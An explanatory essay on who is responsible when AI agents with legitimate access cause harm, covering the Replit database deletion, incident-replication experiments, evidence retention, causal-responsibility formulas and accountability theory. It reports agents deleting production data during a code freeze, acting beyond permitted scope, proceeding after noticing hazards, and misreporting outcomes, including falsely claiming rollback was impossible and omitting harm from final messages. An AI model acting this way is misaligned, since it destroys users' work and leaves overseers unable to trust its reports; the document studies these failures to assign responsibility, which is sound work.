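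It is less clear how the agent did it. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent as writing that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran the command "npm run db:push" without permission. A command of that name usually changes a database's structure to match the app's code. If the database really was empty by then, something earlier must have removed the data. The public accounts rely heavily on what the agent wrote afterwards, and the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which described a rollback that included database changes, and the rollback worked. According to heise, the app was a demo that held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

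Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so an agent working on unreleased code could damage live data. SaaStr had never imagined this setup and wonders whether that was its own fault. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the databases automatically, as Fortune reported. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, in a post that NDTV reproduced. SaaStr welcomed the separation but objected that users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

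### Turning the report into an experiment

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim that some feature of the environment (a hazard) made an agent's action harmful. In their version of the Replit case, the agent works on a demo app under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to the project's documentation, testing and production share a database. The tests recreate the table of executives whenever they start, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records.

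The matched control has the same task, freeze and tests, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database. Only the hazard is missing. For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

Here $h$ is the harm (the loss of production records), $H$ means the hazard is present, and $\neg H$ means it is absent. $\Pr[h \mid \dots]$ is the probability of the harm under the stated condition, and $do(\cdot)$ means that the experimenters set the condition themselves. Companies that test on live databases may be careless in other ways too, so comparing them with other companies would not isolate the effect of the shared database.

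If $\tau_M$ is positive, the hazard makes harm more likely. For example, across all the replications, GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions. Its pooled estimate is therefore about 0.179 − 0.002 = 0.177, or 18 percentage points.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the two versions match. Language models built the replications, and a model from another vendor reviewed each one. A scripted reckless agent had to cause the harm when the hazard was present and never in the control. The builders could not add any rule or pressure that the report did not mention. After each session, a program checked the files, database records, payments and sent mail to determine whether harm had occurred. It did not rely on the agent's report, because agents often misreport what they have done.

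The Replit replication differs from the public story in that its agent destroys the data by running tests, not by running the command that Lemkin's agent named. This mechanism is plausible, because *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of an article from The Register, reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database. The replication can therefore show that a shared database leads agents to destroy data by running tests, but not that Lemkin lost his data that way.

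### How often models repeated the harm

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition, which produced 6,439 finished sessions. The agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with a hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of the control sessions.

In these main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications. The paper's headline figure is that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm, but this includes 39 that did so only later. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of those, and the other 16 needed changes such as more turns for the agent or a product detail missing from the first build. The 89% figure shows that most of the reported mistakes are possible for some language model, but not that current models still make them.

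Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. One model caused harm nearly twice as often as another, but harm rates varied much more between replications. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and only some did in the remaining 39. The situation an agent was in therefore predicts harm much better than which of these five models it ran.

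The 2% figure is an average and does not fit the Replit case well. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in its three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three, so most of the deletions must have come from the Gemini and DeepSeek models. The choice of model can matter a great deal when an incident depends on an agent ignoring an explicit instruction.

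The comparison also leaves out progress over time. On 63 of the replications, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of its sessions, while the original five models caused harm in 15% to 35% of theirs.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why the agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications that each model failed most consistently and changed one element at a time. The figures below therefore come from situations in which these models nearly always failed.

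| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the relevant fact but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A warning that names the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task does not mention it | 67% to 100% |
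| The task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit case, the warning stated that the tests would drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded best to such warnings, causing harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. A neutral note of the same length left harm almost unchanged, so the reduction came from the warning's content rather than from the interruption.

Many agents failed to work out the consequence from the fact alone. Transcripts support this. Another model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that a tool output had shown the hazard before the harm in 64 of them. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its own text. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence but did not treat it as a risk. A model may take a hazard into account without writing it down, but the effect of the warning suggests that these agents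 mostly had not.

Somebody must know about the hazard to write the warning, and a Replit engineer who knew that tests could wipe live data would do better to give the tests their own database. Warnings are more useful for hazards that software can detect but nobody can easily remove. For example, Apple's iCloud can replace a file on a Mac with an empty placeholder while keeping the contents online. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, once reorganised a user's documents by copying such placeholders and deleting the originals. An agent maker cannot change how iCloud works, but it could check for empty files and warn the agent that deleting them would destroy the documents.

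### Replaying the harmful step

In the second analysis, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of each harmful session separately. They cut 208 sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose its next step again five times. They then repeated this with single edits to the model's input, such as removing the request for the step or inserting a warning. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, by a statistically clear margin, and a neutral note did not.

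The replications found at least one cause in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 63, the task called for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent to take it, and in 53 the agent had never seen the hazard. These two groups overlap and together account for 94 of the 118 sessions. Another 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated.

In 42 sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step despite a visible warning. Wang and colleagues describe these agents as having seen the hazard and acted anyway. These sessions made up 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49. The other three models had five between them.

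The analysis required 95% intervals that do not overlap, which is very strict for such small samples. With five repeats on each side, that happens only if the model takes the harmful step all five times without the edit and never with it. A warning that cut harm from five times in five to once in five would not count. If every comparison used only five repeats, the analysis has probably missed some causes and may overstate how often models disregarded a warning.

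Replay also tests a narrower question than the matched control. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual (2026)* points out that editing what an agent reads, with its surroundings fixed, measures only the effect of the information. A replay of the Replit session can show whether a warning would have stopped the agent from running the tests. An experimenter has to separate the databases and run the session again to learn what would have happened with that setup.

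### Responsibility for the hazard

These results support a claim against whoever created the hazard or left it in place. In the Replit case that was mainly Replit, which had chosen to use one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin could have asked about this. But according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the article, Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of a manager with no coding skills. A company has a weak basis for blaming customers for not inspecting its set-up if it sells to people who cannot do so.

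The experiment is designed to measure the hazard's contribution, because only the hazard differs between the two conditions. An experiment that kept the hazard and changed the model could find that the model also contributed heavily. In the iCloud case, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 destroyed the documents in every session and the matched controls lost none, which suggests that the placeholders caused the loss. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer made the mistake, although the placeholders were still there. Either a different environment or a better model would have saved the files, so the causal evidence alone is not enough to divide responsibility between the parties behind the environment and the model.

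The models that acted despite a warning strengthen the case against the model developer. If an agent maker adds clear warnings and its agent still destroys a database, the maker can show that it dealt with the most obvious weakness, and the developer has to explain why its model disregarded the warning. But the agent maker still chose that model, and could have tested several models before releasing the agent. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running all 108 replications on one model at between $0.54 and $47.

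The most common cause is that the task itself asked for the harmful step. In that case the agent was following instructions, and the mistake seems to be the deployer's. But a request to run the tests, for example, is dangerous only if the tests can reach live data, so whether the user is to blame depends on whether they knew, or should have known, about that hazard.

### Failed replications and shipped products

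The builders never managed to reproduce twelve incidents, even with older models and later changes. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud systems, including versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The reports of these seven include the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it, so the builders had to guess the rest. In the DataTalks.Club case, for example, much depended on an old state file arriving halfway through the work.

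In some replications, newer models avoided mistakes that older models made. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 repeated sessions of Summer Yue's inbox case or in 60 of the Lobstar Wilde transfer, where the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B repeated the original mistake. Newer models may no longer be prone to these mistakes. The simulations may also lack something that made the real situations harder, such as weeks of earlier conversation.

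All the main runs used one simple program to connect the models to simulated tools. As a check, Wang and colleagues also tried ten destructive incidents in two released products, without approval prompts. They tested GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each destroyed the iCloud documents in all three sessions of that incident and caused no harm in the other 27 sessions. In the Replit case, both asked for permission before acting.

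This is encouraging, but the same two models did about as well in the simple program, so the products' own safeguards probably don't explain the result. The sample is also small. By the $3/n$ rule, 27 clean sessions are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 11%, which would be very high for a product people use every day.

The replications contain some errors. In seven, the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard. Another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications, and for only 6 of them did the rebuilt and original replications agree on whether the harm recurred. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 18% or more and 1% across the whole set, but both are reasons not to rely on a single replication in a dispute about a single incident.

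### Other tests with harmless tasks

ROGUE-AI starts from reported incidents. Other researchers invent ordinary tasks with a hazard in them, which gives them more control over the details but less evidence about what happens in practice.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products on 500 such scenarios, for a total of about 7,500 runs. One scenario closely resembles the payroll case. A user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. Three of the four products deleted the password file.

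The wording of the request affected how often the agent went too far. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never did so when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where they also varied other features. Tests that spell out the limits may therefore make agents look safer than they are with real users, who rarely state limits.

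The product mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went too far in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Agent makers can apparently prevent much of this behaviour without changing the model. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, and rates differed nearly twelvefold between combinations of agent and model. Its software was designed to run more tests on the scenarios that most often caused trouble, so the 19.51% does not estimate how often agents go too far in ordinary work.

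*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, the agent books a spa session for a client. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming alone. The openly available and lower-cost commercial models made such harmful bookings in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings, excluding one weaker agent that also struggled with harmless tasks. For the general-purpose models, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22% when the user's request included one sentence stating both facts.

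Some of these agents recognised the problem. In more than 80% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict in its reasoning and then confirmed the booking anyway. In the ROGUE-AI transcripts, by contrast, no agent named the hazard. The models and tasks were different, so either finding may hold only for its own setting. A warning is less likely to help an agent that notices a danger and proceeds than one that fails to notice it.

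Zhou and colleagues also found much larger differences between models than Wang and colleagues did. The Claude and GPT models they tested made harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs. Most of these configurations did so partly by leaving harmless tasks undone, but GPT-6.1-sol on a low reasoning setting completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks. A model developer therefore could not easily argue that the environment made this kind of harm unavoidable.

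The service provider's design can determine whether a mistake becomes a permanent loss. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small open models ordinary jobs, including an urgent request to free disk space, on nine database systems. With default settings, permanent loss of protected records ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. Rates varied about as much by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%. In over half of the trials with a loss, only a backup copy of one table disappeared, so the figures overstate the damage to live data. The agents also made destructive mistakes on Cassandra, but by default it takes a snapshot before emptying or removing a table, and Kaya and colleagues could restore every protected record from those snapshots.

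## Reconstructing what happened and measuring each party's contribution

A replication can show that a hazard often leads agents to cause harm. Someone investigating a particular loss also needs to know what the agent did, what it had read and whose credential it used. Several companies usually hold the relevant records, and some of them delete theirs within weeks.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a person's mistake back to the organisation around them. It divides possible causes into system factors, which come from how companies built the agent; contextual factors, which come from the particular task and its surroundings; and cognitive errors, which are visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour. The term "cognitive" does not imply that agents think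 as people do. In the payroll case, an investigator might find that the agent never looked inside the folder (a cognitive error), that its account could delete the folder (a contextual factor) and that the product did not require confirmation (a system factor).

To test such explanations, the investigator needs three kinds of information.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who usually holds it |
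|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, tool outputs, written reasoning, actions and times | What the agent had read when it acted | The agent maker and the company hosting the model |
| System documentation and access: model version, settings, change logs and the code around the model | Whether a design choice or an update made the mistake more likely | The model developer and the agent maker |
| Tool information: what the tool could do, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after | What the action changed and which credential allowed it | The service provider and the deployer |

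Activity logs are the most useful of these, because an investigator who has the complete input can rerun the harmful step on the same model, but they are often deleted quickly. As of May 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. An ordinary mistake by an agent would not normally violate those policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt out of storage. A shop that discovers wrong refunds in its quarterly accounts may therefore find that the conversations behind them no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents handle money or use people's accounts, though such logs also contain the most private information.

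A model's name does not identify the exact system, because developers update models without renaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model but could only suggest which combination of changes was responsible. An outsider would have needed the version number and the change log to do even that.

Tool information matters because the same command can have very different effects. For example, investigators could not explain the DataTalks.Club deletion from a log of commands without the state file that determined what the command removed.

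The public rarely sees any of this evidence. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports seldom include the model version, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) or the tool output just before the harmful action. Of the 51 replications that at first failed on their five main models, 11 needed a product detail missing from the reports. Companies also have a reason to limit what they document, because it is unclear how their records might affect their liability. In some legal systems, though, a party that cannot produce its records may face a presumption against it.

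### Accurate records that do not connect

Even complete records may not settle a dispute. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the customer challenges the charge. The retailer's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent maker's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the task the customer gave the agent. The retailer and the payment service therefore cannot rule out that the customer placed the order by hand or later told the agent to buy the shirt.

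The customer authorised the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, so the retailer receives a valid access token that does not include today's instruction.

Under Luitel's remedy, before the agent does anything, the agent maker translates the customer's instructions into limits that other companies' software can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the customer approves them. The agent maker then digitally signs a record linking the customer's account, the agent, the task and the limits. Every request carries a random task reference, which each company stores with its own records in a form that reveals later changes. At checkout, the retailer compares the purchase with the signed limits and refuses it because they don't allow one.

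Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces some of these records, but it does not specify how long companies must keep them or who bears the loss. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. NIST, the US standards institute, plans to begin with agents that operate inside a single organisation, so its initial work would not cover the shirt purchase.

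A task reference would help most when the user has stated the limit the agent broke. In the payroll case, it would link the deletion to the request to free 40 gigabytes, which nobody disputes. The firm and its suppliers would still disagree about whether that request covered deleting the only copy of the payroll.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

An outsider harmed by somebody else's agent often does not know whose records to ask for. Chocron and colleagues propose tracing the agent with a marker they call a canary, which could be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary into a message or web page that the agent will process. The agent passes the text to its language model, so the code appears in the logs of the company hosting the model. The investigators send that company the code and a narrow time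 window, and the company searches the sessions active at that time for the matching account.

Exact codes worked almost perfectly in the tests when the agent's operator was not trying to hide. Ordinary processing can still destroy a code, for example when speech recognition transcribes it incorrectly or the agent's software shortens a long conversation. In those cases, investigators can use features of the content, such as a caller's mood combined with an unusual topic. They secretly choose $k$ features from a larger list, and the host looks for sessions that contain at least $m$ of them. Each feature may be common, but the combination is rare within a few minutes of traffic.

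The method works only while the agent is still active, so it cannot identify the source of a single flood of requests that ended yesterday. It also doesn't work for models that people run on their own machines. If a product makes all its customers' model calls through one account, the account the method finds may belong to the agent maker, and investigators would then need the agent maker's records to find the deployer.

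### The agent's own account

Reading an agent's final message or asking it what it did is quick but unreliable. Wang and colleagues compared agents' final messages with what had happened in the simulated environments. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

These figures do not measure how often the agents deceived anyone, because an agent cannot report damage it did not notice. The replications contain many hazards that went unnoticed, such as a test suite that wipes live data. But a user who relied on the final message would have missed the damage whether or not the agent had noticed it.

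Agents can also confess to too much, as the PocketOS agent did. Reasoning that an agent wrote before acting is better evidence because the outcome cannot have influenced it, but Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. An investigator can still use an agent's explanation as a lead and check it against the log.

### From the but-for test to actual causes

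An investigator who knows what happened and wants to measure how much each party contributed will often find more than one cause. In 62 of the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues replayed, at least two different changes to the model's input would each have cut the harm by half or more.

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and describes two situations where it gives the wrong answer.

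The but-for test can miss causes in two kinds of case. In overdetermination, more than one cause is sufficient to produce the harm. If lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire, neither is a but-for cause. In preemption, one cause produces the harm before another would have. Suppose an agent deletes a folder at noon that a scheduled clean-up script would have deleted at one o'clock. The folder would have been gone by two o'clock anyway, so the agent's deletion fails the test even though the agent deleted the folder.

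The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to handle both. An investigator first writes down a model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In that model, an event $X$ is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Both $X$ and the outcome really happened.
- In some variation of the other circumstances, the outcome depends on $X$. With $X$ in place, the outcome must still occur even if the investigator resets any of the steps between them to what really happened.
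- $X$ contains nothing superfluous.

The lightning is a cause because the fire depends on it in the variation without the match. In the folder example, the script never deleted anything, because there was nothing left to delete. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, the loss depends on the agent and not on the script.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) sets out a stricter version, under which the lightning and the match together form one cause and each is only part of it. The paper concedes that there is no convincing way to argue that one definition is right. The result also depends on the model, and Halpern expects many disputes about causes to be about which model describes the situation better. He considers this an advantage because the parties then argue about the right thing.

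### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer database. Four conditions are present:

- $M$: the agent decides to delete the database.
- $P$: the service provider carries out deletions at once, with no way to undo them.
- $D_1$: the company has left a key with full access in a file the agent can read.
- $D_2$: the agent's product has set up its own full-access connection by default.

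The agent needs only one of the two routes to the data. If 1 means that a condition is present and 0 that it is absent, the harm $H$ is

$$H = M \times P \times \max(D_1, D_2)$$

The loss required both $M$ and $P$, so each passes the but-for test. Either the company's key or the connection would have been enough for the agent to cause the loss. The company and the agent maker can therefore each say, correctly, that the loss would have happened without its own mistake. But it would not have happened if neither had made its mistake.

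This is a problem for some newer proposals too. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, measure the causal contribution of a party $p$ by comparing what happened with the same course of events without that party's decisions:

$$\kappa_p = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{what happened}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{the same without } p\text{'s decisions}]$$

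For each route, this is 1 − 1 = 0. They add a rule that parties must not escape responsibility through the system's complexity, but it applies only to parties whose contribution is above zero, so both the company and the agent maker would escape responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on the Halpern–Pearl definition and give each cause a degree of responsibility of

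$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning vote has degree 1. In the database example, the loss already depends on $M$ and on $P$, so both have degree 1. It depends on $D_1$ only after somebody removes $D_2$, which is one change, so each route has degree 1/2.

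The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, works differently. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use it to divide responsibility. Imagine adding the four conditions one at a time and giving all the credit to the one that makes the harm possible. A condition's share is the average credit it receives over every possible order:

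$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}) - v(B_\pi(i))\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of conditions, $\pi$ is an order, and $B_\pi(i)$ is the set of conditions that come before $i$ in it. The function $v$ is 1 if a set of conditions is enough for the harm and 0 otherwise. Four conditions have 24 orders. $D_1$ completes the harm only if $M$ and $P$ come before it and $D_2$ comes after it, which happens in two orders ($M, P, D_1, D_2$ and $P, M, D_1, D_2$). $D_2$ likewise completes the harm in two orders, and $M$ and $P$ complete it in 10 each. Baier and colleagues work with the groups that could have prevented the outcome, which gives the same shares here.

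| Condition | But-for cause | Degree of responsibility | Orders in which it completes the harm | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$: decision to delete | Yes | 1 | 10 of 24 | 5/12 |
| $P$: no undo | Yes | 1 | 10 of 24 | 5/12 |
| $D_1$: key in a file | No | 1/2 | 2 of 24 | 1/12 |
| $D_2$: default connection | No | 1/2 | 2 of 24 | 1/12 |

### Why the measures differ

A degree of responsibility expresses how close the harm came to depending on one condition alone. Several conditions can have degree 1, and the degrees here add up to 3. Shapley shares in a case like this always add up to 1, so one condition's share can rise only if another's falls. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) also points out that the degree depends on the smallest number of changes needed, but not on how many different sets of changes would do, while the Shapley value averages over all combinations.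 As a result, a route's degree is half that of the agent's decision, but its Shapley share is only a fifth of the decision's.

Both measures also depend on how the investigator lists the conditions. The table below shows the results of the same calculations for slightly different models of the database loss.

| Conditions in the model | Share of $M$ and of $P$ | Share of each route | Degree of each route |
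|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, as above | 5/12 each | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| A third route to the data | 9/20 each | 1/30 | 1/3 |
| Both routes treated as one condition | 1/3 each | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two routes, and the missing backup as another necessary condition | 3/10 each | 1/20 | 1/2 |

The second row shows a problem with using the shares to decide what each party pays. A company that leaves a third key lying around has been more careless, but the combined share of the routes falls from 1/6 to 1/10. If the company is responsible for both original routes, treating them as one condition doubles its share from 1/6 to 1/3. Adding the missing backup as a condition lowers the share of the agent's decision from about 42% to 30%, although the agent did the same thing. Each party would therefore have a reason to propose the model that gives it the smallest share.

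Better evidence can settle some of these choices. The model above does not include which route the agent used. If the service provider's log shows that the agent used the company's key, the unused connection resembles the clean-up script that found nothing to delete. In a model that includes the route, the connection is no longer a cause and its degree drops to 0. The key's degree rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if the investigator excludes the unrealistic case in which the connection was available and the agent did not turn to it.

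The log does not change the Shapley shares, because the agent would have used the connection if the key had been missing. Baier and colleagues defend this kind of result with the example of two assassins who shoot a person at the same moment. They would hold both responsible, even if one bullet happens to arrive first. The comparison is weaker for an unused connection, since both assassins meant to kill, while the agent maker may only have chosen a careless default.

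### From contribution to fault

These numbers do not determine who was at fault. The largest shares in the example go to $M$ and $P$, and $M$ is not a party. Somebody would still have to divide responsibility for the agent's decision among the model developer that trained the model, the agent maker that required no confirmation and the company that wrote the request. The formulas do not include a standard of care, so the provider's share is 5/12 whether it hid the lack of an undo or warned about it on every page. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and Baier and colleagues likewise leave out norms and intent.

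Chockler and Halpern do allow for what a party knew, through a separate measure they call the degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations $s$ it considered possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s) \times (\text{degree of responsibility in } s)$$

Their example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The treatment has degree of responsibility 1 for the death but degree of blame 0, given what the doctor believed. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the court should judge blame by what the doctor ought to have known, which would make it high.

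A service provider's degree of blame under this measure depends heavily on whether the question is about harm to a particular customer or to any customer. Suppose the provider expects one customer in 1,000 to lose a database each year because deletions have no undo. Its degree of blame for a particular customer's loss is only 0.001. But if it has 5,000 customers and their losses are independent, the chance that at least one loses a database in a year is over 99%, so the provider could easily have foreseen that this would happen to someone, even though it could hardly have foreseen which customer.

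Hu and colleagues treat foreseeability as a yes-or-no condition, judged by what a reasonably informed party in that role should have anticipated. A party that could not have foreseen the harm has no responsibility, however large its causal contribution. They want companies to build systems that record evidence of both foreseeability and causal contribution, because ordinary logs were not designed to show causes. They accept that people must still judge foreseeability and obligation.

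Their example shows how much those judgments matter. A monitoring program reads the early steps of web-browsing tasks and assigns a failure risk of 0.51 to a pattern they call a misaligned search query. They attribute this pattern to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not specifying what it should retrieve. The score shows that tasks with this pattern often fail, but showing that a better search skill would have prevented those failures would require rerunning the tasks with one.

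People's informal judgments of such cases do not follow any of these formulas either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes how participants judged chains of events in which an AI system and a person both contributed to harm. When the person had set only the goal and the AI had chosen the means, participants considered the AI more of a cause. When the person had set both, they considered the person more of a cause, even though the person was further from the outcome. They also considered the developer a major cause, which reduced how much they attributed to the user but not how much they attributed to the AI. In the database example, they might therefore distinguish between a company that asked for more free space and one that dictated the delete command, but the equation for $H$ is the same in both cases.

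## Blame, human approvers and learning from failure

On most accounts of moral responsibility, someone who contributed to the payroll deletion is to blame only if they also knew what they were doing and had some control over it. When the agent itself chose the harmful step, it can seem that nobody meets both conditions.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary division of responsibility for machines. A manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it is responsible for the result. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is to blame.

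A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift acted on what it had learned in the building, which the manufacturer could not predict and the operator did not control. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

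Unlike the lift, the language model in an agent usually doesn't change during a task, but there is still no manual that lists what it will do with a particular disk. Nobody at the payroll firm, the agent maker or the model developer could have predicted that the agent would delete "old_exports" that day, so Matthias's argument holds for that particular command.

This argument works less well for the risk. Matthias dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that the next one will. But a firm that knows agents sometimes delete the wrong folder can limit its agent's account to temporary files, so it hardly matters which folder the agent picks. Matthias also assumes that society can't do without learning machines, since simpler ones could not explore planets or control traffic, but the payroll firm could have cleared its disk by hand.

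A July 2026 column from SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives the general reply that someone chose every permission, objective and deployment. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) adds that an agent can simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage, so treating it as responsible tempts people to pass their own accountability on to it.

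This reply usually identifies someone who owes an explanation, but it is less reliable for finding someone to blame, because people can choose a permission without knowing what it covers. Crane did not know that his token could delete a database. Pash chose to let Lobstar Wilde spend whatever its wallet held, but that isn't quite the same as choosing to risk the much larger gift that arrived later.

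### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers can dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies can own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) restate all four.

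The problem of many hands describes most permitted-action harm better than the responsibility gap does. In Matthias's cases nobody had enough control, whereas in the PocketOS case several companies each had some control. Thompson held that each official is responsible for their own contribution, however many others contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses it. On this view blame is not a fixed total to be divided, as it is with Shapley shares, so Railway's lack of a delay doesn't make Crane's lack of a backup any more excusable.

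The February 2026 study *Agents of Chaos* provides some laboratory examples. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and unrestricted shell access. Some of the researchers were trying to manipulate the agents, so some failures involved an attacker. The study attributes an agent's behaviour to both the model's provider, which shapes it through training, and the owner, who shapes it through instruction files and tool permissions. People with no authority over the agent can still send it requests.

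In one case an agent was meant to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client altogether, without properly checking that the information was gone. The owner's set-up left out the deletion tool but allowed the agent to disable the client, and the provider had trained the model that chose to do so. OpenClaw's designers also contributed, because their software lets agents rewrite their own standing instructions. After two weeks an agent might be following an instruction that no person wrote, although a person decided to allow the rewriting.

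The study was exploratory and its eleven main cases are illustrations, so they show that responsibility can spread this way but not how often it does.

### The moral crumple zone

When many people share control, whoever was nearest often gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its human operator, who had only limited control over it.

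At Three Mile Island, the operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. When the accident began, workers were unclogging a pipe. Managers had known about trouble with that pipe for weeks and had decided not to shut down the reactor.

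Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring it than flying by hand. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Investigators listed several causes, but American news coverage focused on the crew. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

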